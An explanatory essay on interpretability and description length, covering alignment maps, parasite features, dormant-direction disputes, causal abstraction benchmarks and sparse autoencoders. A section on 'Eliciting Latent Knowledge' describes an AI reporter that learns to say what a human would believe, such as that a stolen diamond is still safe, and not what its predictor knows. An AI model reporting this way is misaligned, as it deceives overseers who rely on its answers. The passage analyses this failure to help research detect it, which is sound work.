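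Soklakov (2002), in *Complexity analysis for algorithmically simple strings*, argues that the constant makes it impossible to use Occam's razor on simple hypotheses. Kepler's ellipses are simpler than the Copernican system with its extra epicycles relative to some machines and more complex relative to others, even though they seem obviously simpler. Soklakov therefore restricts the class of machines so that any extra complexity in a machine shortens its programs by exactly the same amount. A researcher who builds a favourite map into the machine then gains nothing, because the machine's description grows by as many bits as the program saves. But the researcher still has to choose another machine to measure the first one's complexity.

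Description lengths can differ more between practical codes than between universal machines. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that an ordinary hypothesis class amounts to a code that gives everything outside the class an infinite length. A researcher who allows only rotations is using such a code, and no constant bounds the difference between the lengths it assigns and those assigned by a code that includes lookup tables.

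### Two codebooks that disagree

The network with two binary inputs, p and q, is small enough to show a reversal. Its hidden neurons copy p and q, and it outputs p. In the honest interpretation, the algorithm's only variable is p. A rotation through 0 degrees matches this algorithm on all sixteen swaps, because h1 already carries p. A lookup table with twelve free entries also matches it on all sixteen.

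Suppose the first codebook has rotations built in. It uses 1 bit to indicate that a rotation follows and 6.2 bits to give the angle in steps of 5 degrees. Using a table requires defining tables first, which takes 30 bits. The second codebook has tables built in and takes 30 bits to define rotations.

| Map | Rotations built in | Tables built in |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 + 6.2 = 7.2 bits | 30 + 6.2 = 36.2 bits |
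| Lookup table | 30 + 12 = 42 bits | 1 + 12 = 13 bits |

Both maps fit perfectly, so there are no errors to correct, and which map has the shorter description depends only on the codebook. The rotation is about 35 bits shorter under the first codebook, and the table is about 23 bits shorter under the second.

This reversal disappears in a larger problem. For hierarchical equality with three shapes, the table for one variable has 6,480 free entries, while a rotation of a 16-neuron layer has 64 numbers that matter, or about 400 bits at the usual rate. Adding thirty bits for a definition, or even several hundred, makes no difference there. The choice of codebook matters more when the rival maps have similar sizes, as a rotation and a shallow reversible network might.

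### What the receiver already has

The length of a map's description also depends on what its reader can look up. For interpretive maps, the main question is whether the reader has the network's weights.

Sutter and colleagues note that the map in their proof of Theorem 1 requires perfect information about the network, because it depends on what the later layers do with each hidden state. If Bob has the weights, Alice can send a short search program instead of such a map. If he doesn't, she has to send the later layers as well. In the perceptron with three layers of 16 neurons, a map for the first layer would need 576 of the network's parameters, or 4,608 bits at 8 bits each.

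Giving Bob the network's weights without counting their length also shortens the descriptions of legitimate maps, such as Asiaee's selection of neurons, which Bob can work out for himself only if he has the network. Whether to give him the weights this way should depend on the claim being made.

Suppose the claim is that someone could control the network by changing the algorithm's variables. That person has the network, so the map's description length should not include the weights. The gerrymandered map then has a short description, which is consistent with Geiger and colleagues' view that such a map does provide control.

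A claim that a layer stores a variable in an accessible form is different. Reusing the later layers to find suitable hidden states tells us little about how this layer stores anything. Alice should therefore describe the map to someone who doesn't have the weights, though Bob still needs the network afterwards to run the swaps. The total is

L(map) + L(outcomes | network, map),

with no network behind the bar in the first term. This doesn't exclude a map that contains the whole algorithm, but it does stop the map from borrowing the network's own computation for nothing.

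If researchers claim that an explanation can replace the network, Bob should have no access to the network, and Alice has to describe every function she uses. They also need to decide what to describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) contrasts methods that seek short descriptions of a network's activations with its own method, which seeks short descriptions of the parameters that matter on each input. It treats a short description of those parameters as only a proxy for what researchers want, a short description of the computation itself.

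### Separating the model from its interpreter

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) include a separate term for the interpreter in the code length. They draw a model as a diagram in which boxes are components and wires carry information between them. The diagram is the model's *syntax*, and the functions that the boxes compute are its *semantics*. An interpretation assigns each box an explanation in human terms, which must be the same whether one starts from the box's place in the diagram or from the function it computes.

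In the two-part code used by Gauderis and colleagues, the data are the model's own functions. The first part is the explanation, and the second corrects its errors. Since a researcher knows a network's functions exactly, Gauderis and colleagues look for the shortest explanation within a set error tolerance instead of minimising the combined length of the two parts. The tolerance applies to every box separately, so a reader must be able to reconstruct each function approximately from its explanation. Calling a box "a mathematical function" is true but doesn't let the reader do this.

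Nobody has a code for human explanations, so they replace the explanation's length with a sum they call the *compositional description length*:

L(diagram) + Σ L(function of each box) + L(interpretation method).

The first two terms are the *representation complexity*, which doesn't depend on the interpreter. The last term is the *interpretation complexity*, the number of bits needed to relate these functions to human concepts. It is larger when the components are further from the concepts the interpreter already has.

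They prove that an explanation is never longer than this sum. The interpretation method produces the explanation from the model's functions, so a description of the method and the functions is enough to reproduce it. Describing the boxes and their wiring is enough to describe the whole model. For Kolmogorov complexity, though, both steps hold only up to a constant, and a practical code with a fixed number of bits per parameter may not satisfy them. The sum is also only an upper bound, so reducing it from 1,000 bits to 900 might not change a 300-bit explanation.

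A *refinement* redraws the diagram without changing what the model computes, and it is *compressive* if it doesn't increase the representation complexity. The *parsimony criterion* states when a compressive refinement gives a total no longer than before:

decrease in representation complexity ≥ increase in interpretation complexity.

Rearranging the definition this way makes the risk explicit. If components that line up linearly with human concepts are replaced by ones that don't, the description of the model could get shorter while the explanation gets longer.

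Gauderis and colleagues illustrate representation complexity with a linear classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. They compare three diagrams: one with a single box, one with a shared component that feeds both the animal and colour outputs, and one with separate pathways for the two. They use 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire. The last column repeats their calculation with 1 bit per parameter.

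| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Bits at 8 per parameter | Bits at 1 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 | 304 |
| Shared component | 10 | 208 | 1,824 | 368 |
| Separate pathways | 9 | 200 | 1,744 | 344 |

The direction of the inequality can depend on the specific constants, though they write that the constants matter less than the direction. The single box has the shortest description at 1 bit per parameter, which is unrealistically coarse, but also at 8 bits per parameter if each box or wire takes more than about 75 bits. Only the comparison between the other two diagrams doesn't depend on the constants. Separate pathways have fewer parts and fewer parameters, so their description is shorter for any positive number of bits per part and per parameter.

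### When does compression make a model easier to interpret?

Measuring interpretation complexity would require measuring how hard people find each model to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues avoid this by asking for a *comonotonic* code, meaning that if a model M′ has a representation code no longer than M's, its interpretation complexity is also no greater than M's. Under such a code, every compressive refinement satisfies the parsimony criterion, because the left side of the criterion is at least zero and the right side is at most zero.

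The result follows immediately from the condition, so the argument depends on whether the condition holds. The code must put every pair of models in the same order as their interpretation complexities, though it need not match the sizes of those complexities. Two models with representation codes of equal length must therefore be equally easy to interpret. The code in the worked example gives the same length to all classifiers with the same diagram, whatever their weights, so a classifier with recognisable weights gets the same length as one with scrambled weights. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that this code is not comonotonic.

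The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Separating the pathways in their example saves 80 bits, so the refinement satisfies the parsimony criterion as long as the new components take at most 80 more bits to interpret. They argue that the separated components are no harder to interpret, which is plausible for a case this simple but would need checking in a language model.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) conjectures that people can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn when they generalise, and calls this the *principle of explanatory optimism*. Gauderis and colleagues expect a suitable code to exist because of a weaker version of the conjecture, limited to most of the important behaviour. They propose codes that favour properties such as sparsity, low dimension and hierarchy. They stress that their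 theorems don't assume the conjecture. If it fails for some model, they write, compression with a comonotonic code will fail too, and the researcher will find no successful refinement. But if the researcher is wrong to think the code is comonotonic, compression may succeed and produce components that nobody understands.

### Hoping instead of believing

For readers who don't want to treat explanatory optimism as a belief, Gauderis and colleagues suggest a *luckiness function*. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* defines this as a weight v(θ) ≥ 0 on each model θ in a class. The weights needn't sum to 1, so they needn't be probabilities. The weights determine which data count as lucky, meaning that the statistician gets good results from a small sample. A statistician can favour models with few variables in the hope that they will predict reasonably well, without believing that the truth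 involves few variables.

The corresponding code, *normalised maximum likelihood*, gives data z the probability

max_θ p_θ(z)v(θ) / Σ_z′ max_θ p_θ(z′)v(θ),

where the sum runs over all data sets z′ that could have occurred. Its logarithm measures the complexity of the class. Among all codes, this one has the smallest worst-case excess over the best model in hindsight, after allowing for the weights. Gauderis and colleagues conclude that a mistaken hope makes the code suboptimal but leaves the worst-case guarantee intact.

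That is true, but the guarantee limits the number of bits, not how hard the components may be to understand, and the parsimony result still needs the code to rank diagrams in the right order. In prediction, more data can make up for an unlucky choice of weights. A finished network is a single fixed object, so no growing sample can correct a code that ranks its diagrams badly. A luckiness function therefore lets a researcher use a code without believing in it, but gives no reason to think the code tracks interpretability.

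The complexity also depends on the choice of function, as *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020) points out. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* recommends equal weights by default if they keep the sum finite and there is no clear reason to prefer some models, because they then give the best worst-case predictions.

This default works well for the network with two binary inputs. When every map gives definite answers, the complexity of a class is the logarithm of the number of different answer lists that its maps can produce. Lookup tables can produce any answers for the twelve free entries, so their complexity is log₂ 2¹² = 12 bits. As a rotation's angle goes round the circle, the sixteen answers change at only a few points, so rotations can produce just six lists (ignoring angles at which a swap lands exactly on the threshold). Their complexity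 is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The rotation therefore gets the smaller penalty, and the calculation doesn't require choosing how precisely to write an angle.

The result still depends on the choice of class. A class that contains only the one successful table has a complexity of zero, so a researcher who picks the class afterwards can still get any result. Going through every list of outcomes is also impossible for a real network with thousands of interventions, but training maps on shuffled outcomes, as Pimentel and colleagues did with probes, would give a rough idea of how many lists a class can fit.

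### Linearity as a prior

When codebooks give different results, someone who treats code length as an objective quantity can appeal to the invariance theorem, but only for differences in code length much larger than the theorem's additive constant. For smaller differences, the codebook is better understood as a prior about how networks store information.

The restriction to linear maps is the most common prior of this kind. It rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, find that many papers use the hypothesis to justify linear methods without testing it. They argue that it is true or false only for a particular model, layer, feature and data set. In one network trained on the board game Othello, for example, the concepts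 "my piece" and "your piece" suited a linear code better than "black piece" and "white piece" did. Linear probes reached 99% accuracy for the first pair and only 62–75% for the second.

Lee and colleagues also list exceptions. Some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, and others represent numbers in addition problems as a spiral. A circle is a problem for a codebook that allows only one direction per variable. But a circle fits in a plane, so a rotation that gives the variable two coordinates could still capture it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

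Linearity is an approximation, so the code shouldn't give non-linear maps an infinite penalty. A codebook could instead give linear maps 99% of the probability and all other maps 1%. Choosing a non-linear map would then add 6.6 bits to the map's own description, which better predictions of a few dozen outcomes could offset. Linearity would remain the default, but evidence from interventions could overturn it.

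On a third view, the right codebook depends on who will use the interpretation and for what. Gauderis and colleagues take this view of explanations, whose complexity they call subjective. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) includes the user in the definition, as someone with a fixed vocabulary and limited resources for combining its terms. A user whose vocabulary includes "small" and "round" can describe a detector for small round objects in three symbols, while another user might need a long list of examples. The two can agree on what the detector does and still disagree about the length of the explanation. This view suits claims about understanding, but a stated prior seems better for claims about how a layer encodes a variable, because other researchers can test it on other networks.

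### Choosing a codebook in practice

A researcher should fix the codebook before looking for maps, just as a sender and receiver must agree on a code before they see the data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* notes that at most 2^k objects can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. So at most 1,024 maps can be described in ten bits or fewer, and it is unlikely that any of them will match a long list of outcomes by luck.

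More data can often make up for a poor code chosen in advance. The same paper shows that if a rule has a k-bit description, choosing the shortest rule that fits takes on the order of k/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε. If a codebook makes the right map's description 300 bits too long, reaching an error rate of 1% would take roughly 30,000 extra interventions, and Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on over a million. But more interventions of the same kind won't separate two maps that match on all of them, as the rotation and the table do in the small network.

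The ranking should also hold under several reasonable codebooks. If the researcher can't decide between two, she can combine them by adding one bit that identifies which one is in use. In the small example, the rotation then takes 8.2 bits and the table 14, so the rotation is shorter by about 6 bits. But if defining rotations took 20 bits instead of 30 and defining tables took 5, the rotation would still be shorter under the combined codebook, while under the table-based one the table would take 13 bits and the rotation 26.2. Reporting only the combined total would hide this disagreement, so it is better to publish the ranking under each codebook and treat a reversal as a sign that the evidence is inconclusive.

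## Can a cheap map still misdescribe the mechanism?

A complexity penalty works against lookup tables because they take many bits to describe, but it doesn't rule out a wrong map with a short description. Sutter and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* that such maps exist even among linear maps, which usually look more trustworthy than non-linear ones.

### Reading from one direction and writing to another

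A direction in activation space is *discriminative* for a property if an activation's position along it shows whether the input has that property. It is a *steering* direction for an output if pushing activations along it reliably changes that output. In a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, one direction can be both, because positions along it separate singular subjects from plural ones and pushing activations along it changes the verb. A *parasite feature* combines a discriminative direction for one property with a steering direction for an output unrelated to that property.

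This example again uses the hypothetical copy of a language model with an extra neuron that registers gender and has no outgoing connections. The neuron's activation, g, is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The model chooses the verb using the position s along one direction, and the verb is plural if s is above 0. The numbers are invented, and every singular subject has s = −0.5.

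The claim that the model uses "is" after masculine subjects and "are" after feminine ones is false, but it passes the test if the alignment map's first coordinate lies at 45 degrees between g and s. The following swap uses "The man next to the counter" as the base and "The woman next to the counter" as the source.

1. The base has (g, s) = (−1, −0.5) and the source has (1, −0.5). They differ by 2 in g and by nothing in s.
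2. The map treats g and s as parts of one variable, so the swap spreads the difference over both and adds 1 to each.
3. The new state is (0, 0.5). Since s is now above 0, the model continues with "are", just as the false claim predicts.

The gender neuron still has no effect on anything. The verb changed because the map turned a difference in g into a change in s.

This worked only because s started close to the threshold. If singular subjects had s = −3, adding 1 would leave the verb singular, and a rotation can't add more, because it has to write along the same direction it reads from. A general linear map can read with one vector, r, and write with another, w:

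new activations = base + (r · (source − base)) w.

With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2), the swap adds 2 to g and 4 to s. That takes s from −3 to 1, so the verb becomes plural.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can join a discriminative and a steering direction in this way, even if the model never connects them, as long as some amount of amplification meets two conditions. It must be strong enough to push every activation across the threshold when base and source differ in the property, but weak enough that small differences within a class, such as those between "woman" and "girl", push none across. They prove a stricter version for rotations, which can't amplify and therefore need the two classes to be far apart already.

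### Verb agreement and two-digit addition

Sutter and colleagues tried the false rule about gender on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, which handles real gender and number agreement well. Their map rotates the layer, applies a linear transformation to two of the new coordinates, and swaps one of them, so it is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new ones, scoring it with the same log odds-ratio as CausalGym. The map made gender control the verb in many layers, and more strongly than rotations did.

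The false rule also scored well with rotations, though. In Qwen2-1.5B, its best score was 2.83 with the more flexible map and 2.03 with a rotation, meaning that the swaps multiplied the odds in favour of the intended verb form by about 17 and 8, respectively. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation scored slightly higher than the more flexible map (2.53 against 2.46). For comparison, the more flexible map scored 4.3 on genuine number agreement in Pythia.

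Nobody would propose that English verbs agree with gender, so this parasite is harmless. The other experiment tested a hypothesis that researchers might well believe. Mueller and colleagues (2025) had suggested, in a benchmark for interpretability methods, that a language model might add two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, adding the tens digits, and separately recording whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry variable in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations had failed to find the carry variable in the model. The more flexible map, trained on 34,400 pairs, succeeded and worked best in layer 20.

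Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to change the answer by n instead of 10 when the carry changed. For every n from 1 to 9, accuracy was at least 96.6%. No sensible algorithm for addition changes the total by 3 because the ones digits carried, so the map's success with 10 is not evidence that the model uses a carry variable, or that the earlier maps were just too weak to find one.

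They also looked for signs that the discriminative and steering directions were unrelated. For gender and verb number, the meaning of the features is enough to show this, since a competent model has no reason to connect them. They also checked geometrically, by moving prompts to points all over the plane of the two transformed coordinates and recording the outputs. In both tasks, the two classes of prompt were separated along one diagonal and the output changed along the other. Before being moved, the prompts all lay in a region where the output didn't change. With genuine number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produces their own verb form.

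Deleting the plane from Llama's layer 20 lowered its accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes gave 99.12 ± 0.13%. So accuracy hardly depends on the plane, although the drop is larger than the random variation, and networks can sometimes compensate for a missing component. The results for other values of n seem more convincing to me.

 The experiments don't rule out that Llama has a carry variable somewhere else, perhaps in a form that no linear map can read.

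### The price of a parasite

The swap depends only on r and w. In a layer with d neurons these contain 2d numbers, but only 2d − 2 are free, because r · w must equal 1 and doubling r while halving w gives the same swap. That is twice as many as for a single rotated direction. Llama's layers have 4,096 neurons. The table gives description lengths at ½ log₂ n bits per number, where n is the 34,400 training pairs. It also shows how many interventions a perfectly accurate map would need to save more bits than its description takes, if the receiver knows that each answer is one of two equally likely numbers.

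| Map | Free numbers | Price in bits | Interventions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rotated direction | 4,095 | 30,900 | 30,500 |
| Separate reading and writing vectors | 8,190 | 61,700 | 65,500 |

With 34,400 interventions, this code would accept the rotated direction and reject the parasite, but only because of the sample size. There are 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, which gives about 65 million pairs of base and source. With a million of those pairs, the parasite would take 82,000 bits to describe and could shorten the description of the data by up to a million bits. A parasite that needs only a rotation takes as many bits to describe as a correct direction in the same layer, so no penalty per number can distinguish them.

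The parasite takes even fewer bits under other codes. A prequential code never sends the map, and 400 pairs were enough to learn the false rule about gender. If the receiver has the network, the sender could also send a recipe for the map, such as "read along the difference in mean activations between masculine and feminine subjects, and write along the difference between singular and plural ones". Choosing each property from an agreed list of 1,000 takes 10 bits, and the amplification might take another 7. Assuming these differences work as the two directions, the whole map takes 27 bits, while a correct map that needs only one property takes 10. A few dozen successful swaps would save enough bits to make up for the parasite's length.

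Changing the answers, as in the experiment with other values of n and in CausalGym's control tasks, is a better test than increasing the penalty for complexity.

### The dispute over dormant directions

Researchers had already argued about a narrower version of this problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that has three hidden neurons, h1, h2 and h3. For an input x, their activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h2 + h3, which equals x. Neuron h1 is disconnected from the output. Neuron h2 is *dormant*, meaning that it could change the output but is 0 for every input.

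Swapping h3 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 also changes the output to 5, but it does so by changing the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). This works because the disconnected neuron, h1, differs between the two inputs, and the swap uses that difference to change the dormant neuron, h2, which affects the output.

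Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names, first in the feed-forward block of layer 8 and then in the residual stream. The residual stream is the running total to which every component adds its output. Earlier work on this model had found that the feed-forward block contributes little to the task. The block has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect its output.

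The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's lead for the right name over the wrong one, and how often the wrong name won. A 100% reduction brings the average lead to zero. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for choosing the name, and the "disconnected part" of the residual stream is the part they don't read.

| What was swapped | Lead reduced by | Wrong name won |
|---|---|---|
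| Feed-forward block: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the effect in the feed-forward block came from a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole block had no such effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the search had created a pathway instead of finding an existing one. In the residual stream, all three swaps worked, which suggests that the direction there carries the order of the names.

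Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a correct direction will usually overlap with dimensions that later layers ignore, because nothing stops earlier layers from writing to them. They apply Makelov and colleagues' test to h3 in the three-neuron network, which everyone agrees carries x. Removing the part of that direction that later layers ignore leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, a swap along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject h3.

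This counterexample works only if the remaining vector is left shorter than length 1. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives an output of 5. But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the direction halfway between h1 and h2, because the network's output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer, and both candidates become that direction once the disconnected part is removed. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues also note that the network's distinction between dormant and faithful directions is artificial, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges their roles.

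Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in the feed-forward block flipped at most 4.2% of the answers, while the model gets 91.6% of them right. They read this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the answer, so one of them can matter without flipping it alone. The objection is also weaker against their second experiment, in which single directions in GPT-2 XL's feed-forward blocks changed the facts the model gave, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole block had a negligible effect.

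Sutter and colleagues treat these illusions as a special case of parasite features. A parasite's discriminative direction may be one that the model uses for something else, and its steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. Removing disconnected dimensions would then miss the parasite. Swapping the whole activation vector is a useful check in some of these cases, and it needs no map. In the gender neuron example, the swap replaces (−1, −0.5) with (1, −0.5), and the verb stays singular. The check is less helpful for the carry in addition, because swapping the whole vector also replaces the other digits.

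### Ten systems with known explanations

Nobody knows for certain which explanation of a language model is correct. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) therefore built a benchmark from ten simulated systems with accepted explanations. The systems include an early microprocessor, a small transformer compiled from a known program that ranks the numbers in a list, and a gas of 128 particles, which the ideal gas law describes at low density. The researchers wrote each map by hand, then made incorrect versions of each explanation, for instance by reversing a comparison.

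They tested over thirty metrics. A good metric had to give a correct explanation an error of at most 0.10 and an incorrect one at least 0.15. The candidates included MDL, two related scores (AIC and BIC) that also add a complexity penalty to a measure of fit, and scores based on compressing inputs or outputs.

Metrics that test interventions separated correct from incorrect explanations best. Some others had reasonable precision but low recall, meaning that most of the explanations they rejected were wrong, but they accepted many other wrong ones. Scores based on the *information bottleneck*, which reward a representation for compressing the input while keeping what is relevant to the output, gave high errors even to correct explanations. Mallows' Cp, another score with a complexity penalty, applied to only some of the systems.

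Méloux and colleagues also designed six controlled failures, in which the wrong explanation is hard or impossible to detect from ordinary behaviour. No observational or information-theoretic metric, MDL included, detected them consistently. In one, for example, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the wrong explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so neither needs any bits to correct its predictions of z. Their MDL scores can differ only in the bits used to encode the formulas, so either could score better.

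The benchmark applied MDL to ordinary outputs, so it did not test a code for the outcomes of interventions. Such a code could detect the mistake. If we set m to 6, the system gives z = 9 but the wrong explanation gives z = 7, so a sender would have to encode a correction.

However, interchange interventions do not detect it. If we take m from a run with x = 5 and insert it into a run with x = 1, z becomes 13 in both the system, where m is 10, and the wrong explanation, where m is 15. The swap checks only the output, so it does not expose the difference in m. One could also say that the explanation is correct up to a change of scale, which a more flexible map would supply. IIA detected only two of the six failures.

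The researchers' own metric, the *causal abstraction error*, detected all six. It works as follows.

1. Choose some of the explanation's variables at random and set them to random values.
2. Use the map to find matching values for the system's variables, and set those too.
3. Run both and compare the results, expressed in the explanation's variables.
4. In some trials, also add noise to the *unmapped* variables, which the explanation treats as irrelevant. The explanation predicts that this changes nothing.
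5. Average the disagreement over many trials.

Step 4 matters when a system has a hidden pathway. In another of the six failures, y is true if m is true or if exactly one of a and b is true, but the explanation is that x determines m, m determines y, and a and b do nothing. Because a and b never differ in ordinary runs, their pathway to y stays inactive. Interventions on x and m alone don't reveal it, but noise in a and b does. Without step 4, the metric did not detect this failure or another in which an unmapped food supply affects a population of prey.

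For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a wrong explanation reliably. If an explanation is wrong on only a small fraction p of inputs, the number needed grows in proportion to 1/p. The evidence for step 4 is narrower than the full benchmark, because at most two of the ten main systems have any unmapped variables to perturb. It comes mainly from the two controlled failures that the researchers designed around such variables.

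The test would also expose the parasite in the gender example. The false claim implies that only the coordinate halfway between g and s matters to the verb. Noise in the other coordinate also changes s, so the verb can change while the mapped coordinate stays fixed. But in a real language model, the unmapped coordinates also carry information about the rest of the sentence, so adding noise to them would change the output even if the explanation were correct. A researcher would therefore need an algorithm that accounts for more of the computation, or a more careful choice of noise.

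Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their metric doesn't exclude gerrymandered maps complex enough to pass. Their benchmark didn't test this, because they wrote the maps by hand instead of searching for ones with low error. A complexity penalty counts against a map that does the algorithm's work through a long list of special cases, while a test of unmapped variables counts against a short map that leaves out something the system uses.

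### When the simplest map predicts what people believe

Both tests assume that someone can state the right answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, considers a map whose answers people can check only in some cases. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter is an interpretive map, much like a probe.

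People train the reporter on cases they understand well enough to label. They want it to learn *direct translation*, which means reporting the predictor's own information about the diamond in human terms. But it could instead become a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. They differ if, for example, a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor's activations may encode the theft, but a person watching the video would believe the diamond is safe, so the human simulator would report that it is.

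Christiano and colleagues point out that a complexity penalty can select the human simulator over the translator, even though both reporters fit the training labels. This happens when the predictor represents the world so differently from people that the simulator is the simpler map. If the predictor tracks something unlike objects and places, a rule for finding "the diamond" in its activations could be very long, and it could get longer as predictors become more capable. The simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions from video, and there is no reason for the length of that model to grow with the predictor's capability.

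When the labels are correct, more training questions don't help a two-part code favour the translator over the simulator, because neither reporter has errors to correct. If people label some questions wrongly, more questions favour the simulator. With mistakes in 1% of 10,000 yes-or-no labels, a perfect translator needs about 800 bits to correct its disagreements with the labels, while a perfect simulator needs none because it predicts the mistakes too.

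A penalty on computation time looks more promising, because the simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning from the video, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But translating between very different representations could take a lot of computation, possibly more than imitating a person. Translation time may keep growing with the predictor, while the time needed to imitate a person is limited by how much thinking people do.

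These are worst-case arguments, not experimental results. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible situation in which a training method would fail, without claiming that this situation is the likely one. A predictor might represent diamonds in a way that makes translation short and fast, in which case a penalty would help. But if translation is longer and slower than simulation, combining the two penalties still favours the simulator.

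## Do interpretability claims reduce to data compression?

A human simulator can have the shortest code and still describe people's beliefs about the diamond rather than the predictor's own information. Similarly, whenever a researcher picks an interpretation for its brevity, she may get a description of whatever she compressed and learn little about the network.

1. The best interpretation is the one with the shortest code.
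2. The data and the codebook determine which code is shortest.
3. So the best interpretation describes the data and not the network.

Interpretability claims don't necessarily reduce to data compression if the network helped to produce the data. Activations depend on the weights as well as the inputs, so a description of them is partly about the weights. Researchers can learn more about what a description covers by varying the inputs and weights separately. If new inputs change the shortest description while the weights stay the same, the description is at least partly about the inputs. If different weights would leave it unchanged, it isn't about the network. The results depend on whether a researcher compresses activations, weights or behaviour.

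### Compressing activations

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites the activations of a larger one as a weighted sum of a few directions in activation space, drawn from a long list called the dictionary. Each direction is called a *feature*. The encoder assigns every feature a number for each activation vector, zero for most of them. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds up the results, which should approximate the original vector. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and guess what it stands for. So a sparse autoencoder is an interpretive map that produces its own candidate variables, whereas a probe is trained to detect a variable that someone has already named.

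Training usually rewards accurate reconstruction and a small number of active features. The second goal alone favours ever wider dictionaries, because adding entries can keep reducing the number of active features at a fixed accuracy. Eventually the dictionary becomes a lookup table, with a separate entry for every activation vector and only one feature active at a time.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use a two-part code to avoid this. Alice sends the decoder once, and then the active features for each activation vector. If L₀ features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each active feature's number takes B bits, one vector takes at most about

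L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits, because Alice also has to say which features are active. The table applies the formula to one layer of GPT-2, with B = 7. Each vector belongs to one token, meaning a word or part of a word, in a text of up to 128 tokens.

| How Alice sends one vector | Numbers sent | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| Existing sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
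| One entry for every possible text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row because its authors multiplied the 1,999 bits of the index by the 7 bits of the value, whereas the formula adds them. They explain this in the comments on a longer post, also called *Interpretability as Compression*. The autoencoder has the shortest code with either figure, but the comparison favours it because it recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing.

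The formula leaves out the decoder because Alice sends it only once. This is reasonable for the existing autoencoder, whose decoder has 19.2 million numbers. At 7 bits each, that is 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens. But a dictionary with one entry for each of those billion tokens would need only 30 bits for an index, so the formula would give 37 bits per vector, far below 1,405. This memorising dictionary does worse only when we count its decoder, which adds 5,376 bits per token. The formula therefore rules out memorisation only if it includes the decoder, as the full two-part code does. Testing the autoencoder on new activations would also help, because a memorised entry rarely matches a new vector.

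Within a sensible range of sizes, the formula gives a rule for choosing the width. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary adds one bit for each active feature, so it shortens the code only if the number of active features falls from 65 to 62 or fewer. Ayonrinde and colleagues chose a width this way for images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of many widths to the same error on new images (0.0150) and used about 5 bits per active number. An intermediate width gave the shortest code, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrower dictionaries contained small fragments and wider ones contained nearly complete digits. Strokes seem the best description of the three, but that judgement comes from looking at the pictures, and this is one small data set.

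Ayonrinde and colleagues don't accept that the shortest code gives the best interpretation. A non-linear decoder could compress the activations further, but the meaning of one feature might then depend on all the others. With 25,000 features there are 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to check. The researchers therefore require *independent additivity*, which means that the explanation of several active features together must be the sum of their separate explanations. An ordinary decoder meets this condition because it only adds vectors. According to the longer post, compression alone isn't enough to guarantee interpretability.

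### The same weights with a different dictionary

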